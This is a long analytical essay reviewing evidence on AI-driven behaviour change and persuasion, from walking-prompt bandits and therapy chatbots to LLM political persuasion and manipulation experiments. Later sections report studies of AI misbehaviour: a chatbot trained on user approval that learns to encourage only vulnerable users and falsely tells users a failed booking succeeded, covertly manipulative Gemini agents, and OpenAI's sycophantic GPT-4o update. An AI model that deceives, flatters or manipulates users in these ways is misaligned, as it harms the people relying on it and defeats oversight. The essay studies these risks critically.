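The makers of health coaches, tutoring programs and advertisements set out to change what people think or do, and many measure whether they succeed. Companies that run feeds mainly want attention, and any change in their users' opinions may be a side effect. Tennenbaum, writing in Asia Times, cited products designed to change behaviour as evidence that AI for this purpose is already widespread. As far as Tennenbaum knew, most of the people involved had agreed to it, but the article called it "a small step" to uses that people are unaware of. If narrow systems can condition people in ordinary life, trials of these products should be among the easiest places to see it.

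### How a system learns which message to send

In 2024 Google researchers tested a system that sent users of Fitbit activity trackers one message a day encouraging them to walk more. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, describe how it chose the messages:

1. Each night the system collects what it knows about a user, such as age, weight, survey answers, steps over the past week and recent messages.
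2. A model estimates how well each of 12 options would work for that user. An option is one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, sent in either the morning or the afternoon.
3. The system usually picks the option with the highest estimate. In 20 to 30 per cent of cases it picks at random instead, so that it keeps learning about options the model may have underrated.
4. The tracker counts the user's steps over the next 24 hours. The change from the user's normal level is the reward, which the system uses to improve the model.

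HeartSteps, a walking app, handles the random element differently, by setting the chance of sending a prompt equal to the estimated probability that it will help (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, *Did we personalize?*, 2023). If the data so far imply a 70 per cent chance that a prompt will get this user walking now, the app sends it 70 per cent of the time. Researchers have run four trials of HeartSteps since 2015, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026).

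Both systems are contextual bandits, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that chooses according to the user's current situation. The basic form counts only the reward that follows each choice, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The Fitbit system therefore did not choose today's message for its effect on how responsive someone would be next month. HeartSteps also uses a simple linear model instead of a deep network. Trials of such systems show what learning from feedback can do, but they show less about deep learning or long-horizon training.

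### Trials of health messages

Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three groups got messages from the same collection, chosen either at random, by a fixed rule based on a survey of what kept each person from exercising, or by the learning system.

In the first month, the learning system raised walking by 296 steps a day compared with no messages, from a starting level of about 5,600. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test, the gain was 210 steps, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. Compared with random messages, the system added 218 steps in the first month and 147 in the second, though the second figure could easily be due to chance.

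Neither random messages nor those chosen from the survey had a detectable effect compared with sending no messages. The survey rule drew on an established theory of behaviour change, but it sent some people messages that relied on pavements or stairs they did not have nearby. As in the button-pressing experiments, learning from data made up for gaps in the designers' knowledge, at least for a month. The analysis covered only 7,711 people, because many had walked too much to qualify or had provided too little data. The result may therefore not hold for people who lose interest in their tracker.

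The system may have learned more about people in general than about individuals. It sent more messages about people's ability to exercise, which users also rated highly, and more messages in the later time slot. It is hard to tell whether such a system has adapted to a particular person. Some HeartSteps records look as though the app had learned when a user responds best, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that an algorithm that chooses partly at random can produce such patterns by chance. They propose rerunning the algorithm on simulated users whose responses follow no such pattern, then checking how often one seems to appear.

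A smaller trial, called REINFORCE, reported a larger effect. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened. For six months, 29 of them also received a daily text. A reinforcement-learning system chose each text's features, such as a positive or negative tone, a mention of loved ones, or a count of the days the patient had taken their pills. Its reward was the fraction of the day's doses taken.

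Patients who got the texts took 74.3 per cent of their doses, compared with 67.7 per cent in the control group. Adjusting for differences between the groups raised the gap from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The estimate is fragile because it depends so much on the adjustment. The control group also got no motivational texts, so the trial can't show whether learning worked better than an ordinary daily reminder.

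Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, compared messages chosen by a learning system with messages chosen at random. They followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by 19 per cent with the system's messages, 1.6 per cent with random ones and 3.9 per cent in a control group that received only a weekly question about mood. But the learning system's group started lower, so some of its gain may be a return to normal. In the researchers' model, it ended at about 3,800 steps a day, compared with 3,760 for random messages and 3,620 for the control group. The learning system also skipped messages less often than the random one, so its users may have walked more because they received more messages.

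The largest test used a system that combines a deep network with a database of health knowledge. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that 84,764 users of the Healthy 365 app who got daily messages for 12 weeks took 6.17 per cent more steps than a similar number of matched users who got none. The groups were matched on age, sex and earlier activity, which is weaker than random assignment. Still, the gain is close to the 5 per cent that Lee and colleagues found in their first month. A few hundred extra steps a day could matter for public health, but it is a modest change for any one person.

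### How prompts wear off

In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 adults could get up to five prompts a day for six weeks. The app chose at random whether to send each one, so researchers could compare the next half-hour with and without a prompt. At the start of the study, a prompt added 167 steps to that half-hour, an increase of 66 per cent. The average increase over the six weeks was 35 steps, which could be due to chance.

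Yu and Qian (2024) reanalysed the trial minute by minute in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*. People responded about 10 minutes after a prompt, and the effect was gone after about 40 minutes. Prompts worked mainly in the first quarter of the study, roughly the first ten days. Suggestions to stand up and stretch wore off faster than suggestions to walk. Yu and Qian suspect that people got used to them, and recommend more varied messages.

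However, another analysis, *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), estimates that a prompt at the start may have raised daily steps in the sixth week by 344. That would be a remarkable effect for a single notification, and in such a small trial it may be mostly noise. If it is real, early prompts help start a habit even though later ones do little.

Heart patients responded similarly. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) studied 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation. In the first month, a text raised steps over the next hour by 17 per cent among Fitbit users and by 10 per cent among Apple Watch users, though the Apple Watch result narrowly missed statistical significance. Using the person's name made no detectable difference, and no other feature of the texts had a consistent effect.

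Conditioning theory offers one explanation for the fading. Most of these messages are cues, not rewards. A pigeon trained to respond to a light that signals grain will stop responding if no grain follows. A person who obeys a message that says "take a walk" gets nothing beyond whatever the walk itself is worth to them. The trials are therefore a weaker test of operant conditioning than Tennenbaum's examples suggest.

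### Therapy chatbots

Tennenbaum's example of a therapy chatbot was Woebot, which mostly guided users through scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (2017), Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile assigned 70 young adults to Woebot or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group. Anxiety fell in both groups, with no clear difference. Two of the three researchers worked for Woebot's maker, which shut the app down in 2025.

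*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reported a larger effect for Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies. The trial recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put about half on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression had improved by about 0.85 SD more in the Therabot group, and the advantage remained at eight weeks. Users spent an average of six hours with the chatbot.

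An effect of this size would be easy to notice, but it is partly due to the comparison with a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no attention and know that treatment is coming, so almost any treatment looks better compared with them than with another active treatment. Therabot also runs on language models, so it is a specialised product built on a fairly general system. Woebot is the better test of narrow software, and its effect was about half as large.

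### Adaptive tutoring

In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) tested Mindspark, a program that chooses exercises to suit each child's level and mistakes. A lottery among 619 pupils in Delhi gave about half of them free places at after-school centres. Each session combined 45 minutes on the software with 45 minutes of small-group teaching.

After about four and a half months, pupils who won places on Mindspark scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those who lost. The tests were independent of the software, so the children had learned something they could use elsewhere. On the schools' own exams, only the Hindi marks clearly improved. Many pupils were years behind in mathematics, and Mindspark taught them at their own level, which was below the official curriculum that the exams tested.

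The trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the small-group teaching. It also measured learning rather than conditioning. Tennenbaum's argument would require evidence that a program has changed what children want or how they behave when it is switched off, and higher test scores don't show that.

### Advertising matched to personality

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with Facebook advertisements that reached about 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages popular with extraverts or introverts. For a beauty retailer, the extravert version showed women dancing in a crowd, and the introvert version carried the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women whose advertisement matched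 their presumed personality were about 50 per cent more likely to buy something than women whose advertisement did not.

The absolute effect was much less impressive. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 women. At that rate, a 50 per cent increase means roughly five more purchases per 100,000 women. Almost no one bought anything whether the advertisement matched or not, though the increase may still be worthwhile for a retailer that pays little for each view.

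Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned users to advertisements. Within each target audience, Facebook's software chose who saw an advertisement, partly by predicting who would respond. The matched version may therefore have reached people who were more likely to buy anyway. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to produce the pattern they had found, but their study can't rule it out without random assignment.

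Cambridge Analytica had advertised a political version of the same idea. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the company's records and reported to Parliament in 2020. It found mostly standard data-analysis methods and signs that staff doubted what the company was telling customers. The regulator also thought the models would have been much less accurate for people outside the data used to build them. It found no significant involvement by the company in the 2016 Brexit referendum. The company misused personal data on a huge scale, but that is not evidence that it could change votes.

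A better test of targeting compares it with sending everyone the best available message. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested many political advertisements in advance, used machine learning to find which worked best on whom, and then showed new participants the advertisement predicted to work best on them. When all the advertisements addressed the same policy, targeting was at least 70 per cent more persuasive on average than the alternatives, which included the single best message. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of two policies, and using more than one personal characteristic added no detectable benefit. A campaign could get most of the benefit with a fact as basic as party membership. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no significant advantage when GPT-4 tailored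 its political messages to each reader.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Researchers have tested hundreds of nudges, such as reminders, defaults and changes in wording. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined published studies and found an average effect of 0.43 SD. However, studies that find an effect are easier to publish, which inflates such averages. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues note that a reanalysis that corrected for this put the average at 0.04 SD, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Their own schedule for the two-button task had an effect of 1.16 SD, almost 30 times the corrected average.

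Some nudges can work even when the average effect is near zero. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the full records, including unpublished trials, of two American "nudge units" that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average for trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. Selective publication of small studies explained much of the gap, so effects seem to shrink outside the laboratory partly because the published effects were overstated.

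The rest of the shrinkage is probably real. Unlike the players in the two-button task, someone who gets a walking prompt may already prefer to stay put, because they are in a meeting, have a sore knee or dislike the rain. Walking also takes effort, whereas pressing one button is no harder than pressing the other.

Measuring over a short period can also overstate how much an intervention changes behaviour. HeartSteps counted steps in the half-hour after a prompt, and some of those may be steps the person would otherwise have taken later that day, so the effect on the whole day could be much smaller. Most laboratory studies end before people have had time to get bored with the intervention.

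### Hidden and hostile use

Nearly everyone in the health and tutoring trials had agreed to take part and wanted the change the system was designed to produce. Fitbit users who sign up for a walking study, for example, presumably want to walk more. A hostile system would lack that cooperation, so these trials probably overestimate how well the same methods could push people towards something they oppose.

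The evidence suggests that secrecy alone does little to make up for the lost cooperation, even though people can't resist an influence they haven't noticed. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, told people that the default option on a form was there to influence them, and the default still worked about as well. In 2012 Facebook secretly reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that this changed the emotional tone of users' own posts by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

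Hostile designers can also use deception, obstruction and false urgency, which a health trial would not allow. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told Americans that they had been enrolled in a data-protection plan and would soon have to pay for it. When the options to accept and decline were equally clear, 11 per cent kept the plan. Mildly manipulative screens raised this to 26 per cent, and aggressive ones that made it tedious to refuse raised it to 42 per cent. These screens used no AI but had a far larger effect than any walking prompt. But they influenced a single decision, and the aggressive version made people angry, which would be a problem for a company that needed them to come back.

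Whether trials of willing participants overestimate or underestimate a system's power therefore depends on the behaviour it is designed to encourage. They are likely to overestimate its power to overturn firm beliefs or impose unpleasant habits. They may underestimate its power to encourage things that people find tempting but would rather limit, such as scrolling, gambling or impulse buying, because the system can exploit an existing urge instead of having to overcome reluctance, as a walking app does. The closest evidence comes from companies' own tests, such as one at Kuaishou in which a new ranking model raised live-stream revenue by more than a third.

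## Whether more general models influence people more

A walking app can encourage someone who already wants to walk more, but changing a person's mind about immigration, or talking them into a bad investment, usually takes an argument. To argue well, you have to know the subject, follow what the other person says and guess what is holding them back. This suggests a serious objection to the claim that narrow systems can threaten society. If influencing people requires broad knowledge and an understanding of minds, any system good enough at it to do great harm would not be narrow, and the danger would come from general AI.

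*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, gives the objection some support. Jones and Bergen argue that wide knowledge helps because a little-known fact can give someone a reason to change their mind. For example, chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories may have succeeded partly because they had information on obscure versions of the theories and the best replies to them. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes and wants, may also help. But Jones and Bergen also list advantages that have little to do with generality. Software writes quickly and cheaply, and developers can train it on the reactions of huge numbers of people.

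Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy, is a borderline case. The game's seven players negotiate in private and need allies to do well. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how Cicero predicted what other players intended to do and wrote its messages accordingly. It came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. An earlier program had learned a version of the game without messages by playing against itself, with no human data, and it did very badly against opponents trained on human games. Cicero therefore needed language and a model of its opponents' intentions, but only for one game with fixed rules. Political arguments can turn to any subject, so they may require much more.

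### Model size and written messages

If the objection is right, influence should grow strongly as models become more general. Nobody has a good direct measure of generality, so researchers mostly compare models by size, on the reasonable assumption that larger models handle a wider range of tasks. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of early studies, reports that larger and newer models tended to persuade better, but that the gains shrank at the largest sizes.

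The most careful of these comparisons is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They had 24 language models write 720 short messages on 10 American policy issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers' opinions by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

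gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds about 2.9 points, whether from 100 million to 1 billion or from 30 billion to 300 billion, though the second step is far more expensive. Direct comparisons involving the largest models showed even less benefit. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people.

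To find out why size helped, the researchers scored the messages for length, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Only this last score reliably predicted persuasiveness, and once they controlled for it, the effect of size was no longer significant. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the result is plausible. Small models often persuaded nobody because they wrote nonsense or went off topic. Writing a persuasive short political message seems to require a minimum of general language ability, and further ability seems to add little.

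### What makes a chatbot persuasive

General ability might matter more in conversation, where a model can answer questions, than in a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. They were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

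The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
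| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly chance |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but what developers did after the initial training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, both probably much larger models. Size made no reliable difference among commercial models, but their developers had trained them so differently that an effect of size would be hard to see.

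The most relevant result for narrow systems comes from training for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a "reward model" on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and used the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

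The small model trained for persuasion matched a large one with the help of a reward model, a specially trained GPT-4o, so a much larger model was choosing every reply the small one sent. The experiment shows that a small model can write very persuasive replies if something else picks out the good ones, but not that a small model could do the picking. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use the method to get around the safeguards on commercial models. To use the method as tested, those people would still have needed OpenAI's service to train the reward model.

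The results on personalisation count against the part of the objection about minds. Some models received the user's reasons for their opinion, and others were trained on data that also included age, gender and party. None of this added more than a point. Models told to use psychological techniques did not do especially well either. Those told to reframe the issue in terms of the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's own experiences, were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. But a model can learn a lot about someone from the conversation itself, so the small gain from extra information doesn't mean understanding the user is useless.

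The number of checkable claims a model made mattered more. Each additional claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between experimental conditions. About 81 per cent of the claims were broadly accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods are probably a by-product of producing so many claims.

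In 2020 Kokotajlo's post on persuasion tools, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, predicted that software would one day produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. By 2025 chatbots could argue for almost any conclusion, but information about the audience had so far proved much less useful than the prediction implied.

### Voters, debaters and newer models

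Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points. In these experiments too, the chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence. These effects are large for an election, but the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, which most voters have no particular reason to do.

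Newer models are not clearly much better at persuading people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

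Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their own figures support this only weakly. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted support by 15.9 percentage points in August 2025, and its successor shifted it by 16.7 in November. The shift rose from 11.7 to 14.5 points between GPT-4.1 and its successor, and fell from 14.1 to 13.6 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and its successor. Grok 4 was tested both times and its effect fell from 12.7 to 10.7, which suggests that the second study's different design could alone change the results by about 2 points. The main evidence for progress is an earlier study by the same group, in which an older Claude model did no better than campaign advertisements.

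The differences between developers were more consistent, with Claude models the most persuasive overall in both studies and Grok the least. The advantage of facts and evidence was less consistent. When Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, it made no difference on average. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Persuasion therefore depends on more than the amount of information.

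*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of what broad knowledge contributes. It compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

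The researchers then made the AI wait about a minute and a half before each reply and write roughly 50 words instead of nearly 300. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. So AI's lead over expert humans, at least in text, seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. A narrow system could have that speed and volume too. But even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters on ten different policies, which takes a good command of language and a lot of knowledge.

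Five to ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the earlier *Science* experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. A single conversation with a very capable model therefore has a small lasting effect. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might be affected more, but these experiments didn't test repeated conversations over months.

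Opinions are also easier to change than behaviour, and the same methods may not work for both. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But how much an approach changed attitudes did not correlate with how much it changed behaviour, and instructing the AI to provide information had an advantage only for changing attitudes. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

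### Manipulation without better arguments

These experiments mostly concern open argument, in which people can judge the reasons they hear. Jones and Bergen define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Manipulation is closer to the conditioning that worries Tennenbaum, and it might seem to require an even better understanding of people than open argument does.

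Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine making a purchase or dealing with an emotional problem. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first agent tried to help. The second secretly tried to steer the user towards a harmful option, and the third did the same but also had a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

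In the emotional scenarios, 42 per cent of decisions shifted towards a harmful option after a conversation with the agent that had only a hidden aim, compared with 13 per cent after one with the helpful agent. In the financial scenarios, the figure was about 61 per cent for the agent with only a hidden aim. For the helpful agent, the paper gives 28 per cent in its results and 36 per cent in its abstract. The psychological tactics did not significantly change how often people shifted. Most people found all three agents helpful.

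This suggests that a hidden aim is enough and that a manipulator needs no special expertise. But the language model probably had some expertise already, since its training text would have included many sales pitches. The gap between the agents also somewhat overstates the harm, because the helpful agent was guiding people to the good option. Comparing the manipulative agents with no advice would show how much harm they did. Participants also had little reason to be suspicious, because they didn't stand to lose money or damage a friendship.

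Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as getting someone to put more of an imaginary investment into a risky fund. They instructed one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided information.

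On public policy, the version told to use manipulative tactics did so in 30 per cent of its replies, and the version told not to deceive did so in 9 per cent. Yet the two were about equally effective, and both worked better than the cards. On health, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. The version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. Tests for this danger therefore have to measure the effect on people as well as what the model writes.

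### Chatbots trained on approval

In these studies the researchers gave the model a goal of influencing someone. The unintended scenario needs a system that learns to manipulate because its training rewards it, as a recommender could if changing its users raised engagement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this can happen with a chatbot trained on user approval. They used the following procedure:

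1. Llama-3-8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, talks to thousands of simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users give each conversation a rating, equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the highly rated kind of reply more likely and the badly rated kind less likely.
4. The updated chatbot goes back to step 1, and the cycle repeats.

One set of simulated users asked a therapy chatbot for support with things they wanted to do but shouldn't, such as taking drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users respond this way, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2 per cent from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate replies.

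A booking assistant learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because users disliked hearing about the error. When the researchers used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the assistant largely stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and for abusive language often failed to detect a problem.

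The researchers simulated the users and decided how the vulnerable ones would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice. It does show that a short-sighted objective is enough to produce the harmful behaviour, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten turns, but this was unstable and didn't make the behaviour significantly worse. The chatbot was a fairly small model, but it still needed enough language ability to detect from a few sentences that someone was easily led.

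Something similar, though milder, happened with real users a few months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. People who tried the new version in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

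OpenAI's account shows that the update made a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, probably in part because of approval ratings. It doesn't show that the model learned to single out vulnerable people, or how many users came to harm in those few days.

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

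These allegations are unproven. The states might not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, because much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety. If the suits lead to the release of internal records, those could show whether the company knew that some users were unusually easy to influence. Like the sycophancy episode, the suits concern a general-purpose model, so even a complete victory for the states would provide little evidence about feed rankers.

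### Where language becomes necessary

A narrow system can already influence people by ordering items, timing messages and controlling rewards. X's ranked feed and the reward programs in the two-button task influenced people without producing or understanding an argument. Both systems needed records of what people did and control over something those people would see or receive.

A feed ranker can also draw on the knowledge and eloquence of its users. It doesn't have to write a convincing post about immigration if people have already written thousands and it can learn which ones hold attention. This is a good reply to the objection, because a narrow system can spread arguments that it could never have made. But it can only choose from existing posts, and it can't answer the particular doubt that stops someone from agreeing. In the *Science* study, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive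 than a written message, which gives a rough idea of how much persuasive power a ranker lacks because it can't converse.

Answering doubts on any subject does take broad ability. The chatbots in these experiments are not narrow by the definition used here, even when trained for a single purpose. Llama with a reward model for persuasion could argue about 707 issues, and it could presumably still help with a recipe or a letter. Selling such a model as a therapy app or a campaign tool restricts how people use it but doesn't remove its other skills. X's ranker, by contrast, is narrow because it can't hold a conversation, even though it has a language model's design.

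There may be systems in between. A company could train a small model to argue about one ballot measure and do nothing else. Such a model would be narrow but might be quite persuasive, since a single issue involves a limited number of facts and objections. None of these experiments tested a system like that. Cicero shows that combining language with a model of other people's intentions can work within one game, but the rules of Diplomacy don't change when a player raises a new subject.

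The objection therefore holds for systems that persuade by arguing, but not for systems that influence people by arranging what they see and what they are rewarded for. Even persuading by argument requires far less than general intelligence. Qwen1.5-7B could not do most of the mental work that people do, yet its political messages were about as persuasive as messages written by humans. This supports Tennenbaum's broader claim. Chatbots don't support the stricter claim about narrow systems, which has to rest on the evidence about feeds, reward schedules and prompts.

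One product can also combine the two kinds of influence. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers optimised it for the number of exchanges per session. This objective is as simple as a feed's, but Xiaoice can hold a conversation. The developers reported that its conversations averaged 23 exchanges, compared with 9 when people texted each other.

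## How small effects on individuals could add up to social harm

Most people in these experiments changed very little, whether the influence came from a feed, a prompt or a chatbot. Small changes in individuals can still add up to a large change in society, depending on how many people change, whether they change in the same direction, and whether the changes last.

### When small shifts matter and when they cancel

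Seven weeks of using X's ranked feed shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations (SD), enough to move someone at the median about five percentile points. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed polarization by about 0.03 SD, or about one percentile point.

Shifts this small can decide a close vote. Suppose opinion follows a bell curve, the country is evenly split, and everyone votes for the side they lean towards. If every voter moved 0.12 SD to the right, the right would win by 54.8 to 45.2 per cent, a lead of nearly 10 points. A shift of 0.03 SD would give it a lead of 2.4 points. If only one voter in five used the feed, the leads would be about 1.9 and 0.5 points, and many elections are closer than that.

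This calculation overstates the danger because it treats opinions as votes. X's feed changed people's views on current issues but not their party loyalty. Besides, almost anything can tip a very close election. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency, and a confusing ballot paper in one county may have changed the result. A feed that tipped such an election would have changed history, but it would not control the country, because it would need another near-tie to do it again.

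A small shift in the average can have a larger effect at the extremes. On a bell curve, about 1.35 people in 1,000 are more than 3 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If everyone moves up by 0.12 SD, about 1.99 in 1,000 are past that point, an increase of 47 per cent. In a country with 50 million adults, the number would rise from about 67,000 to 99,000. This matters for harms that need only a few people, such as political violence. But the calculation assumes that extremists move as much as everyone else, and none of the experiments shows that.

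Shifts can partly or fully cancel when systems push people in different directions. If 60 per cent of people move 0.12 SD to the right and 40 per cent move equally far to the left, the average moves by only 0.024 SD. An even split leaves the average where it was but moves the two groups 0.24 SD further apart. The effects of rival feeds can therefore cancel out in an election while dividing the voters. If the same people use both feeds, the effects may also cancel within each person.

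Time matters as well. Suppose a feed adds a shift of d every six months, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated shift survives into the next six months. The total approaches

d / (1 − ρ)

If d is 0.03 SD, the total levels off at 0.06 SD when half of the effect persists and at 0.3 SD when nine-tenths does. In the conversations with AI persuaders, about 15 per cent of the shift remained after five to ten months. At that rate, the total would never rise much above the effect of the first dose. Changes in which accounts people follow may last much longer, so the true figure for feeds could be anywhere in this range.

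### Tennenbaum's supersystem

Effects are less likely to cancel if one system directs many others. This is the role of the supersystem in Tennenbaum's argument, which the Asia Times article builds up roughly as follows:

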